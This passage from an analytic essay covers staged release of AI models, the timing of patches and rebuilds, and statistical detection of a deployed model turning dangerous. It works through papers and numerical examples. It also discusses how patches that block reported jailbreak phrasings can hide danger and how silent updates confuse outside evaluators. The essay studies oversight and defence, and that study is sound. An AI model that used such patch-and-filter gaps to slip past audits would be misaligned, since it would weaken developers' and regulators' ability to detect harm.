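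A first stage of 58 percent is also far larger than any cautious developer would choose. It results from assuming that evidence grows in proportion to the share of users. For a popular AI model, one percent of users may produce millions of conversations, plenty to find a common fault. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this with a model in which a test on m users produces information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed for certainty and α is below 1. If κ is a tenth of the population and α is one half, a test on one percent of the population has a 32 percent chance of being informative. As α approaches zero, even a tiny test becomes almost certain to be informative.

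Their regulator first decides whether to permit release or require a test on limited users. After the test, it decides whether to permit wider release or order withdrawal. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and a regulator that can't observe the developers' beliefs can't set the right tax. They give Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

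### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A technology is either good or bad. Its level can represent how widely a firm deploys it or how far the firm develops it, and this level can only rise. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad. What anyone knows about the technology depends on both its level and the date. The two can interact, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after a technology has been widely used for some time.

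The firm chooses the path, and it knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. It is also more willing to take risks than society would want, because it either captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the level the technology may reach in each period. The firm can choose any level below the cap without paying anything, but the penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive. The cap rises when the regulator's evidence is good and doesn't change when the evidence is bad. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

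They prove (Theorem 1) that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits in the class they consider gives society a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit. The proof starts with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. With such a firm, no rule can do better than the regulator choosing the path directly, so the value of that path is the most any rule can guarantee. A speed limit always delivers at least that much. A firm under the limit can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and it will do so only when it prefers slowing down to continuing. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, society also benefits from slowing down in those cases.

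Theorem 2 shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is robust to both the firm's knowledge and its preferences and that the regulator never has reason to abandon. Other rules can match its guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later see a better way to continue and want to change them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to danger that research can reduce by letting a bad technology turn good at some rate. This rate may be lower at higher levels because harms are harder to fix at scale. Waiting then allows time for safety research and new laws as well as for gathering evidence. Both theorems still hold when the regulator recalculates its own best path to account for this.

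"Worst case" here covers everything the firm might learn beyond what the regulator knows and, in the stronger version, every degree of excess appetite for risk. It doesn't cover mistakes by the regulator. The guarantee is an average calculated from the regulator's starting belief, so a catastrophe can still happen under the cap, and the guarantee means little if that belief is badly wrong.

To compute the cap, the regulator needs that belief, a discount rate, and society's gain or loss at every level in both states. It also needs a forecast of the evidence it will have at each level and date. That forecast may be the hardest part, and the answer can depend entirely on it. In the two-period example, with a belief of 8 percent and an irreversible release, the best first level is 58 percent of users if evidence comes only from use. It is zero if evidence comes only from a test that catches 75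 percent of dangerous models and whose result will arrive next period regardless of the release level. It is also zero if evidence comes from both, because the regulator will get the test result anyway. Two regulators with identical beliefs and values could therefore set very different limits if they expect different evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

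### An algorithm for choosing the stages

Internet companies routinely release software in stages, often on a fixed timetable. Apple's App Store can spread an update over seven days. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) replaced the timetable with an algorithm that calculates each stage from the results so far. The firm sets a budget, which is the largest total loss it will accept from the trial. It also sets a limit on the risk of ruin, their term for the probability of exceeding that budget.

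1. Before the first stage, the firm fixes the budget and the tolerated risk of ruin.
2. It divides the tolerated risk among the stages. A 5 percent risk split evenly over ten stages allows about 0.51 percent for each. The firm can also hold back part of the budget for later.
3. It estimates the average outcome with and without the update, and how uncertain those averages are. The first stage relies on a prior, and later stages use all the data collected so far.
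4. For any number of users, these estimates imply a bell curve for the total loss at the end of the stage. The algorithm finds the largest number for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the stage's allowance. This only requires solving a quadratic equation. The number never exceeds half the users, because the others serve as a comparison group.
5. If no number qualifies, nobody gets the update in that stage.
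6. Otherwise the firm gives the update to that many users at random, records the outcomes and returns to step 2.

In one of their simulated settings, each stage has 500 users and the budget is 500 points of whatever the firm measures. The prior is deliberately vague, and with an evenly split 5 percent tolerance the formula allows only 13 users in the first stage. The second stage grows to the maximum of 250 if those 13 do one point better on average than the comparison group, and to 139 if they do one point worse. It can grow even after an apparently harmful update because 13 users provide little evidence and nearly all of the budget is left.

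Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each of five situations. In four, the risk of ruin was about 1.2 percent, well below the 5 percent limit, even when the distribution of outcomes was far from a bell curve. In the fifth, the update became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it sizes each stage from past results. Li and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn. One setting roughly reproduced the schedule that the company's data scientists had chosen by judgement, though the individual outcomes in this comparison were simulated for privacy reasons.

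Engineers call a small trial of this kind a "canary" test, and they tend to check its results repeatedly during a stage. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look, and five evenly spaced looks raise a 5 percent false-alarm rate to about 14 percent. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives error bounds that hold however often engineers look, even when devices join at different times and faults take a while to appear. The paper applies them to memory leaks in a real software release, where a device may run normally for some time before it crashes.

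For AI agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting the pass criteria before deployment and letting the risk of a change determine how long the canary test lasts, how many users it covers and who can reverse the change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports little formal work on releasing new versions of a model while the data it works on are changing, and points out that the same change in the data may have corrupted the new version.

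None of this fits rare disasters well. The algorithm of Li and colleagues learns from averages and ordinary variation. If a model does serious harm once in 100,000 sessions, a stage of a few thousand sessions will probably show no harm. The algorithm will then expand the release quickly, so a developer worried about rare incidents has to count them instead.

### What 300,000 clean sessions show

Suppose a dangerous model causes one serious incident per 100,000 sessions on average and a safe model causes none. The developer starts, as before, with an 8 percent belief that its model is dangerous. It lets a small group run 300,000 sessions, and no serious incidents occur.

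A dangerous model would have caused three incidents on average, so the chance that it caused none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Bayes' rule gives

0.08 × 0.05 / (0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92) ≈ 0.004

The belief falls from 8 percent to about 0.4 percent. Before the trial, the developer should have expected 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 incidents from it, assuming all the sessions finish before any reports come in. If the developer instead stops the trial at the first incident, the expected number is 0.076.

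This trade-off is worthwhile if incidents are tolerable. Suppose 100 million sessions would take place after a full release before anyone traced the incidents to the model. Releasing to everyone immediately would cause 80 incidents on average. Running the trial first, and releasing fully only if it produces no incidents, would reduce the average total to about 4.2, most of which comes from the small chance that a dangerous model passes. Continued monitoring after full release would reduce it further.

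The 0.4 percent depends heavily on the assumed incident rate. If a dangerous model causes one incident per 10 million sessions, 300,000 clean sessions lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 8 to 7.8 percent. A developer that considers the two rates equally likely should end up at 4.2 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is dangerous at the lower rate. Clean sessions are strong evidence only against incidents frequent enough that at least one would probably have occurred in the sessions observed.

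### Danger that appears only at scale

The calculation also assumes that the ten-millionth session is no more dangerous than the first, but some harms come from many users or many copies of a model acting together. Thousands of AI agents trading in the same market might cause a crash that a hundred could not.

Suppose that full deployment of a dangerous model would cause 100 incidents a month. If each session carries its own risk, a stage with one percent of users would have one incident a month on average, and a clean month lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 8 percent to 3.1 percent. If the incidents come from pairs of agents interacting, one percent of the agents form about one ten-thousandth of the pairs. The stage would then have 0.01 incidents a month on average, and a clean month lowers the probability only to 7.9 percent.

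Extending the stage doesn't help if the danger appears only above some threshold. Suppose 2 points of the 8 percent belief are for such a danger. Then no number of clean sessions in a small stage can bring the belief below about 2.1 percent.

Li and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that users don't affect one another. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, it corresponds to setting κ equal to the whole population, so that only a full release is certain to be informative. Enlarging the stages gradually helps if the danger also grows gradually, since each stage then gives some warning about the next. Holding each stage long enough for delayed harm to appear also helps. But the last enlargement always brings the system to a scale where nobody has observed it. If the developer can still withdraw the system, it can treat the full release as one more test. If the weights are published,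 it has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations with many copies.

### Danger whose first instance is the catastrophe

Staged release prevents later incidents but not the first, because the developer learns from the first incident that it should stop.

In the clean-sessions example, suppose that a single incident would be a catastrophe. A dangerous model is practically certain to cause one within 100 million sessions. If the developer eventually allows that many and would stop only after an incident, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, whether the sessions come in one release or in twenty careful stages. The stages change only when a catastrophe would happen. Under Bayes' rule, the developer is still right to lower its belief that the model is dangerous after every clean stage, but it reaches a low belief only if it has already run those sessions without a catastrophe.

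Delay may be useful if researchers use the time to find the fault or build defences. Releasing the system to a small group first may also limit the first disaster, for example if the fault damages only the users' own systems. But a pathogen recipe leaked from a trial with a hundred users would be just as harmful as one leaked after full release.

Staged release works much better when less serious incidents precede a catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous model produces one detectable near miss per 100,000 sessions, and only one near miss in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe. The same 300,000 clean sessions still lower the belief that the model is dangerous to 0.4 percent, but the expected number of catastrophes during the trial is now about 1 in 4,000. Before relying on a staged release, a developer should be able to name the incidents it expects to see first and show that it would notice them.

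Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, showed how a firm can go wrong when warnings are absent. In their model, learning comes from developing the technology, and development is irreversible. When harms are "lumpy and extreme", as with an engineered pandemic, each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. The firm can be just confident enough to continue at every step, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. They call this weak optimism. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the resulting loss to society can be unlimited. Their remedy is to charge a fixed fee, allow free experimentation up to a hard quota, and ban development beyond it. The regulator may raise the quota when its own belief improves, but not because the firm has grown more confident.

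The same argument applies to their 2026 paper, which describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. Such a clean record is informative about frequent harms but is weak evidence about the lumpy harms in their earlier paper.

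## Patching and the cost of correction

A model's danger can grow even after a careful staged release. A developer that still hosts the model can correct it repeatedly, but each correction has a cost, so the developer has to decide how much harm to let build up before the next one.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem *impulse control*. A system drifts, and the controller chooses when to pay a fixed cost to make it jump to a better state. *Irreversible investment with fixed adjustment costs* (2018) proves that the best policy in its setting is what economists call an (S,s) rule. The controller does nothing until the state falls to a trigger, s, then moves it at once to a target, S, and waits for it to reach the trigger again.

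An AI developer waits before making a correction because each one has a fixed reset cost, which might include re-running the safety tests, legal review and notice to customers. Without this cost, the developer would correct every small deterioration as it appeared. With it, ever smaller and more frequent corrections would make the total cost grow without limit. *Optimality of two-parameter strategies in stochastic control* (2016) describes the resulting problem as a trade-off between controlling the process and keeping down the number of interventions.

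### The best interval between corrections

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a correction brings the harm from a model down to zero. Harm then grows steadily, so that t months later the model is causing harm at a rate of c × t a month. Each correction costs K, in the same units as the harm. If the developer corrects the model every T months, the harm over one interval is the area of a triangle, cT²/2. Adding K and dividing by T gives

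average monthly cost = K/T + cT/2

A longer interval spreads K over more months but lets more harm build up. The derivative, −K/T² + c/2, is zero when

T = √(2K/c)

With c = 1, a patch that costs 2 should come every 2 months, and a rebuild that costs 50 should come every 10 months. So when a correction costs 25 times as much, the interval between corrections should be only five times as long.

At the best interval, the developer loses as much to harm as it spends on corrections. When K is 50, each amount is 5 a month. *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model* (2026) compares a system with and without a fixed cost, and similarly divides the loss into the fixed cost itself and the value lost by letting the system move away from its best level.

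The average cost is not very sensitive to errors in the interval. If the best interval is 10 months, correcting every 5 or 20 months raises the average cost from 10 to 12.5. A developer whose estimate of K/c is wrong by a factor of four would choose one of those intervals, so its average cost would be only 25 percent above the minimum.

Real systems don't deteriorate at a predictable rate, so it is usually better to correct them based on their state than on a fixed schedule. In the example, the developer would correct the model when harm reached 10 a month. The square-root relationship doesn't require steady growth either. Suppose the state wanders at random around its best level with volatility σ, and monthly harm is b times the square of the distance from that level. If the developer resets the state whenever the distance reaches h, an interval lasts h²/σ² months on average, and the average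 monthly cost is Kσ²/h² + bh²/6. The best average interval is then √(6K/(bσ²)), so if a correction costs 25 times as much, the best interval is again five times as long.

### What discounting changes

With a discount rate r, a developer that waits another month postpones this correction and all later ones, and those later costs then count for less. The interval that minimizes the total discounted cost solves

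rT − 1 + e^(−rT) = r²K/c

| Cost of a correction, K | Best interval, no discounting | Best interval, r = 0.05 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 2.03 months |
| 50 | 10 months | 10.9 months |
| 200 | 20 months | 24.0 months |

Discounting always postpones correction, because the developer pays now to avoid harm later. The effect is small for cheap patches and larger for expensive rebuilds. But 0.05 a month is a steep rate, at which harm a year away counts 45 percent less than harm today. Even a developer with no impatience could use that rate if the model had a 5 percent chance each month of being replaced, since replacement would end both the harm and the need for corrections. At 0.005 a month, or about 6 percent a year, discounting lengthens the 10-month interval by only two or three days.

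The formula assumes that society can absorb the harm and carry on. Regular patching may not be enough if the hazard rate of a catastrophe grows between corrections. Suppose the hazard rate is zero after each correction and rises by 0.0002 every month until the next. Corrections every 10 months leave an average hazard of 0.001 a month, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years. Corrections every 2 months reduce this to 2.4 percent. But the average hazard stays above zero under either schedule, so a catastrophe still happens eventually. Patching can delay it, but some other measure has to slow the drift that raises the hazard between corrections.

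### Buhai's release ladder

Buhai explains the uneven rhythm of AI releases by applying impulse control to a company that can both patch and rebuild.

The company's "technical or reputational" state, z, moves at random. The company observes z continuously. The public gets only noisy readings of it, at the moments when the company publishes test results or release notes. The company corrects z at two triggers:

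- When z falls to the lower trigger, β₁, the company patches. This costs K₁ and moves z to a target, z₁*.
- When z rises to the upper trigger, β₂, the company rebuilds. This costs K₂, which is more than K₁, and moves z to a higher target, z₂*.

Both targets lie between the triggers, and the company makes no correction while z is between them. Buhai calls this pattern a release ladder. If V(z) is the company's value in state z, three pairs of conditions fix the triggers and targets:

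- Value matching: V(β₁) = V(z₁*) − K₁ and V(β₂) = V(z₂*) − K₂
- Smooth pasting: V′(β₁) = 0 and V′(β₂) = 0
- Best targets: V′(z₁*) = 0 and V′(z₂*) = 0

At a trigger, waiting and acting must have equal values (value matching) and equal slopes (smooth pasting), the same two conditions that fixed Dixit and Pindyck's investment threshold. Here the slope is zero because the company ends up at the same target wherever it starts, so the value of acting now doesn't vary with z. V must also be flat at each target, because otherwise landing slightly to one side would be better. Between the triggers, the return on the company's value equals its current profit plus the expected change in its value, minus the cost of publishing. When corrections cost more, the triggers move outwards and the jumps get larger, as in the simple example.

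Buhai shows that these conditions make the two corrections equally valuable after costs, so V(z₁*) − K₁ = V(z₂*) − K₂. The state after a rebuild is therefore worth K₂ − K₁ more than the state after a patch. A company that could reach the better state with a patch would never choose a rebuild, so the ladder has two steps only if a patch cannot reach the second target. That is an assumption about technology, though a plausible one if the patch is a new filter and the rebuild is a new base model.

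The state z is also hard to interpret as safety. Buhai at one point writes that a company needs the rebuild when its state has become very bad, but in his equations the company rebuilds when z is at its highest. Anyone who wants to use the ladder for decisions about danger would first have to explain what z measures and why a company should rebuild when it is too high.

### The silence before a release

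The company also chooses how often it publishes. Buhai lets it stop publishing in a short window around each trigger, under a rule it announced in advance. Everyone can see that it has stopped, so nobody is surprised when nothing is published.

In the model, this silence serves mainly to rule out an equilibrium in which the company chooses at random between acting and waiting, rather than to hide a fault. New results make public beliefs jump, and Buhai argues that this could support such an equilibrium. Without new results, beliefs change predictably and the company acts exactly at its trigger. But his proof weakens this argument, because it rules out random choice over any range of states before it uses the silence. The silence is needed only to rule out random choice at exactly the trigger, and z spends no time there because the company corrects it immediately.

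Buhai also gives a commercial reason for a company to withhold results when customers are about to buy. If public opinion is already rising towards the level at which people will buy, a good result can bring the sale forward only slightly, while a bad one can delay it considerably, so the company would rather publish nothing. The withheld results could include safety results, which are among the disclosures Buhai has in mind.

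The model makes five predictions:

1. Just before a major release, the company publishes less often and its published results vary less. Both measures jump at the release.
2. Published results cluster at two levels, one after patches and one after major releases.
3. When patches are easy to reverse, a company's debts don't affect their timing. Debt may delay rebuilds.
4. Patches come in quick succession after a major release but don't bunch before it.
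5. The deeper the silence before a release, the sharper the jump in adoption when public opinion reaches the level at which customers buy.

Buhai specifies the data and statistical methods for testing each prediction, along with the results that would refute it, but leaves the tests to later work. No one else appears to have published a test.

Some of the predictions would be weak evidence even if they came true. The first is partly built into the measurement, because Buhai records the variation as zero in a month with one published result and as missing in a month with none. Patches would also follow a major release under almost any theory, since new software has new faults. The debt prediction is more distinctive, but testing it requires financial data that private AI companies often don't publish.

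The available evidence on release frequency has the same weakness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted releases of coding-agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to a programmer's files and tools. OpenCode had 18 releases a week and averaged 39.1 patch releases for each minor version. The code editor VS Code had 0.8 on both measures. These figures are consistent with patches being easy to make and large changes being rarer, but they don't distinguish Buhai's explanation from a simpler one, such as a young product having many bugs.

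Researchers may also miss many patches. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience but is not publicly disclosed. A developer might change the classifier that screens requests, or the rule that decides which model answers them, without changing the model's weights. Release notes would then be misleading about when patches happened, which matters for the third and fourth predictions.

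### Whose value the company maximizes

The company in Buhai's analysis chooses its triggers to maximize its own value. When he considers policy, he adds the buyers' gains but doesn't count harm to anyone else. If an AI system could help a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital's losses would matter only if they reduced the company's profits.

Under the simple interval formula, a company that bears a share s of the harm and pays the whole cost of each correction will choose T = √(2K/(sc)). With K = 50 and c = 1, a company that bears a quarter of the harm corrects its model every 20 months instead of every 10, and the average cost to society rises from 10 to 12.5 a month. A company that bears one twenty-fifth waits 50 months, and the cost rises to 26. The gap between private and public costs therefore does little damage unless it is large. Liability could narrow the gap by raising s. Cheaper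 testing and rollback would shorten the interval even if s stayed the same.

Buhai recommends certifying that companies can reverse their changes, which would make corrections easier and seems sensible for society too. He also recommends allowing companies quiet periods if they are short, announced in advance and staggered across the industry, and warns that welfare would fall if companies all went quiet at once. He argues that quiet periods help the company and barely affect buyers, but this argument leaves out people outside the transaction. Even a short silence could harm them if the company has just learned of a dangerous fault. A regulator that allows quiet periods should not let them cover incident reports or serious safety findings.

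### When the patch itself is faulty

A hurried patch can break the system it was meant to protect, and administrators have long had to weigh this against the risk of an attack. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) asked how long an administrator should wait before installing a security patch.

A patch is either faulty or sound from the day its vendor issues it, but administrators find out only as other people install it. The belief that it is faulty therefore falls with each day that passes without complaints. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises, because attackers share tools that exploit the flaw. Beattie and colleagues recommend installing the patch at the earliest time t when

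p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

Here p_fail is the probability that the patch causes a failure, and p_breach is the probability of a break-in without the patch. The three costs are for recovering from a faulty patch, installing the patch, and recovering from a break-in.

To estimate p_fail, they examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of these and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or about 18 percent. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce the problem, but the average was 64 days because a few faults took far longer to emerge, one of them 500 days. Three of the revised patches were also faulty. Adam Shostack, one of the team, later summarized the finding as about one patch in six being replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

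An administrator who waits 17.5 days without hearing of a problem can lower the estimated chance that the patch is faulty from 18 percent to about 10 percent, since 10 faulty patches would remain among 102. Beattie and colleagues saw bends in their curve of faults at 10 and 30 days and suggested those as good times to install. The suggestion is based on only 20 faulty patches, and they acknowledge that more data would be needed to show that the bends are real. Their count could also err in either direction, because they may have missed some revised patches, and where several vendors fixed the same flaw they recorded the patch with the latest revision. They also had no usable estimate of the probability of a break-in, which their rule requires.

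The rule is also slightly wrong. The total risk is lowest where one curve falls as fast as the other rises. Beattie and colleagues claim that it is lowest where the curves cross, which may be a different point. Suppose 18 percent of patches are faulty and half of the remaining faulty ones are discovered every 17.5 days. Suppose also that a break-in does ten times as much harm as a faulty patch, and that an unpatched machine has a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in each day. Counting the harm from a faulty patch as 1, each day's delay adds 0.02 to the expected loss from break-ins and reduces the expected loss from faulty patches by at most 0.007. The administrator should therefore install the patch immediately, with an expected loss of 0.18. Waiting until the curves cross, at about day 7, would raise the expected loss to 0.27. If the daily chance of a break-in were only 0.02 percent, the best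 delay would be about 32 days.

Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later extended the model by treating the arrival of patches as shocks to both the confidentiality and the availability of an organization's systems. They derive when to patch from how much the organization values each. The facts the model has to fit have also changed. *X.js* (2026) studied flaws in software for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. It found that 41 percent of patches in 2021 came out in the 30 days before the public advisory about the flaw, compared with 90 percent in 2026. No more than 17 percent came out after the advisory in any year, so many of the 2021 patches must have been available for over a month before the flaw was announced. Now, attackers can usually read about the flaw while an administrator waits a few weeks to see whether a patch works.

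*X.js* also found that patches have become larger, which may leave more room for mistakes, but it didn't measure how often they fail. It found too few patches with disclosed AI involvement to tell whether AI assistants caused the growth. The typical patch was almost the same size with disclosed AI involvement (160 changed lines) as without it (162). These findings don't update the 18 percent figure from 2002, which shouldn't be applied to AI models without new data.

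As with other software, the evidence that an AI patch is sound comes from the people who get it first. Waiting works for an administrator because other people install the patch first, and Beattie and colleagues noted that their advice to wait would be much less effective if everyone followed it. A developer that patches a hosted model can change it for every user at once, in which case nobody goes first. To learn whether the patch is sound, the developer has to stage it, as it would a release.

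The risk of faulty patches also lengthens the best interval between corrections. If a patch costs 2 and has an 18 percent chance of causing a failure that costs 50, its expected cost is 11, and the best interval rises from 2 months to 4.7. Better testing would therefore let the developer patch more often, as long as the tests cost less than the failures they prevent.

### When a patch hides the danger

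A patch can also break nothing and still fail to fix the security problem, which is one of the risks Beattie and colleagues list. With AI, this is most likely to happen when a patch removes only the symptom that the developer noticed. If testers report ten phrasings that make a model give dangerous instructions, the developer can block those ten and the reported failures will stop, but an eleventh phrasing may still work.

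The models of correction above exclude this by assumption. In the interval formula, a patch returns harm to zero, and in Buhai's ladder it moves the true state of the system. Suppose the AI system also causes a hidden harm of h a month that patches don't affect. The average monthly cost becomes K/T + cT/2 + h. Since h doesn't depend on T, the best interval stays the same. A developer could follow the optimal schedule exactly, and see the visible harm return to zero after every patch, without learning anything about h.

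If hidden harm is growing, patches can also delay a rebuild that is already due. Suppose a patch costs 2 and is needed every 2 months, so that patches and visible harm together cost 2 a month. Suppose also that hidden harm per month rises by 0.25 each month, and that only a rebuild costing 50 can remove it. By the same square-root formula, the developer should rebuild about every 20 months. By then, hidden harm has reached 5 a month, more than twice the combined cost of patches and visible harm. A developer that judges by visible harm alone would never have a reason to rebuild.

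Such a patch also makes clean sessions weaker evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier example, 300,000 clean sessions lowered the probability that a model was dangerous from 8 percent to 0.4 percent. If a filter stops nine in ten of a dangerous model's incidents but leaves its more dangerous failures untouched, the model would cause an average of 0.3 incidents in that many sessions instead of three. The same clean sessions should then lower the probability only to 6.1 percent, but a developer that forgets to allow for the filter will still calculate 0.4 percent.

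The developer can avoid much of this loss. If the filter records what it blocks, and the developer counts each blocked attempt as an incident, the sessions are as informative as they were before the patch. The developer can also test the model with the filter switched off, or ask testers who haven't seen the patch to look for new ways to produce the same behaviour. If these testers succeed about as often as testers did before the patch, it probably hasn't fixed the underlying cause.

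Outside evaluators also may not know which system they are testing. *Silent Updates* examines whether outsiders could use public information to match a model's answer to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it. If they can't, a good result from March may describe a model with a different filter from the one in use in September. The paper adds that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model, whereas many patches change the software around it.

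Blocking a harmful behavior without removing its cause is sometimes enough. If a hosted model can do harm only by giving people certain instructions, and a filter reliably stops those instructions from reaching them, the service is safer even though the model still contains the information. But an estimate that the model is unlikely to be dangerous can't justify publishing the weights if it depends on the filter, since users could then remove the filter.

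## Deciding to pull back on uncertain evidence

A hosted model that was safe at launch can become dangerous later, and the developer usually has to infer this from signals that are sometimes wrong. Withdrawing the model at every warning would keep interrupting a useful service, but waiting for certainty would leave a dangerous model in use. Statisticians call this problem *quickest detection*. In *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, Shiryaev (1963) looked for the method that notices a change with the shortest average delay, given a tolerated probability of false alarm. He found that the best method tracks the probability that the change has already happened.

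### False alarms and delay

Suppose a safe system has the same chance, λ, of turning dangerous every week, and then stays dangerous until somebody intervenes. The developer sees a stream of evidence that looks different on average once the system has turned, and it chooses when to raise the alarm. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard quantity to minimize:

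P(alarm before the change) + c × (expected delay after the change)

Here c is how bad a week's delay in noticing danger is, relative to one false alarm. If c is 0.2, a five-week delay is as bad as one false alarm.

The best policy is a threshold rule on the belief, p. Since λ is the same every week, p contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost the developer can achieve from belief p. An immediate alarm has expected cost 1 − p, the chance that it is false, so V(p) is never above 1 − p. Any fixed plan has one expected cost if the system is already dangerous and another if it isn't, so its overall expected cost is a straight line in p. V is the lowest of these lines at each point, so its graph can only bend downwards. It touches the line 1 − p at p = 1, where an alarm is certainly right. If it also touches that line at some lower belief,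 it can't dip below the line in between. So if an immediate alarm is best at one belief, it is best at every higher belief too.

The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that this rule is optimal when the chance of a change is constant, and close to optimal in many other cases if false alarms must be very rare. A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. A developer that tolerates a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would therefore wait until it is 95 percent sure that a change has occurred.

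The threshold also has a lower limit. Waiting another week adds c × p to the expected loss, because the system may already be dangerous. It also reduces the chance of a false alarm by λ(1 − p), because a safe system may turn dangerous during the week. Waiting is therefore better than raising an alarm while p is below λ/(λ + c), which is 4.8 percent for λ = 1 percent and c = 0.2. If next week's evidence is informative, the best threshold is above this limit, because waiting has option value, as it does when developers wait for a test before release.

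A constant λ is a strong assumption. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *The Virtues of Hesitation*, studied costly precautions, such as an evacuation before a hurricane, when the hazard rate changes over time. If each week of delay saves *a* for certain but risks a loss of *b* if the disaster comes first, the best time to act is when the weekly hazard reaches *a*/*b*, provided that it is rising. If the hazard is falling when it passes that level, it is better not to act, because the dangerous period is ending. The hazard could fall in this way for a model whose users find most of its flaws in the first few weeks, so any precaution would be best taken at the start.

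### A weekly audit

In this invented example, a deployed system has a 1 percent chance each week of becoming dangerous. A weekly audit flags 40 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones. The developer starts with a 2 percent estimate that the system is dangerous and updates it in two steps.

1. The system may have turned dangerous during the week, so the belief rises to 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.98 percent.
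2. If the audit flags the system, Bayes' rule gives 0.0298 × 0.40 / (0.0298 × 0.40 + 0.9702 × 0.05), or about 20 percent.

A second flag the following week raises the belief that the system is dangerous from 20 to about 67 percent. If the audit flags only 10 percent of dangerous systems, the belief is about 6 percent after the first flag and 13 percent after the second.

Suppose the developer pauses deployment when it thinks the probability that the model is dangerous has reached 9.1 percent. This was the break-even probability in the earlier release example, where a safe model gained 10 a period and a dangerous one lost 100. It is the right threshold here if the only loss from pausing is the interrupted service, the audits continue during the pause, and the developer can restore the service as soon as the probability falls below the threshold.

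| | Audit flags 40% of dangerous systems | Audit flags 10% of dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after one flag | 20% | 6% |
| Belief after a second consecutive flag | 67% | 13% |
| Level the belief approaches if every audit is clean | 1.7% | 18% |
| Average time a dangerous system runs before the pause | 2.5 weeks | 8.1 weeks |

One flag from the stronger audit is enough for a pause. After one flag from the weaker audit, the belief that the system is dangerous is still below the threshold, so a pause has to wait for another flag. That takes at least a week and usually much longer, because the weaker audit flags a dangerous system only one week in ten. The last row assumes that the system turns dangerous in the first week. At a loss of 100 a week, the additional 5.6 weeks add about 560 to the total loss.

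Most of the protection in the right-hand column comes from the developer growing more suspicious as time passes. With no audits, the developer's belief that the system is dangerous would rise by about one percentage point a week and reach 9.1 percent after eight weeks. The weaker audit lets a dangerous system run for almost exactly as long. Even if that audit never flags anything, the developer should pause after 12 weeks, because a clean result is too weak to offset another week in which the system could have become dangerous.

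The stronger audit also has a drawback, because it flags a safe system once every 20 weeks on average. Roughly four in five of the pauses it triggers are false alarms. After a single flag, the developer needs three clean audits in a row before its belief that the system is dangerous drops below 9.1 percent again. A safe system is therefore out of service for at least three weeks about every five months.

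A developer that wants fewer false alarms needs much better evidence. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a standard approximation for the average delay, which in weeks is

½ + ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the false-alarm level, roughly one false alarm per 1/α audits of a safe system, and D measures how much the developer learns from an average audit of a dangerous system. For an audit that flags a share d of dangerous systems and f of safe ones, D = d × ln(d/f) + (1 − d) × ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)). D is 0.556 for the stronger audit and 0.021 for the weaker one. At one false alarm in 100 weeks, the average delay is about 9 weeks with the stronger audit and more than four years with the weaker one.

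All these figures assume that the audits' errors are independent. If the same harmless quirk triggers the audit every week, the second flag adds no evidence and the belief stays near 20 percent.

### How much a test detects

Developers seldom know their audit's detection rate. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled what happens when that rate varies with the severity of the danger. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests at each level, y, a sensitivity r(y). The estimated danger of a system is the highest level at which any test detects danger. In the model, tests can miss a danger but never report a false one, so the estimate is a lower bound.

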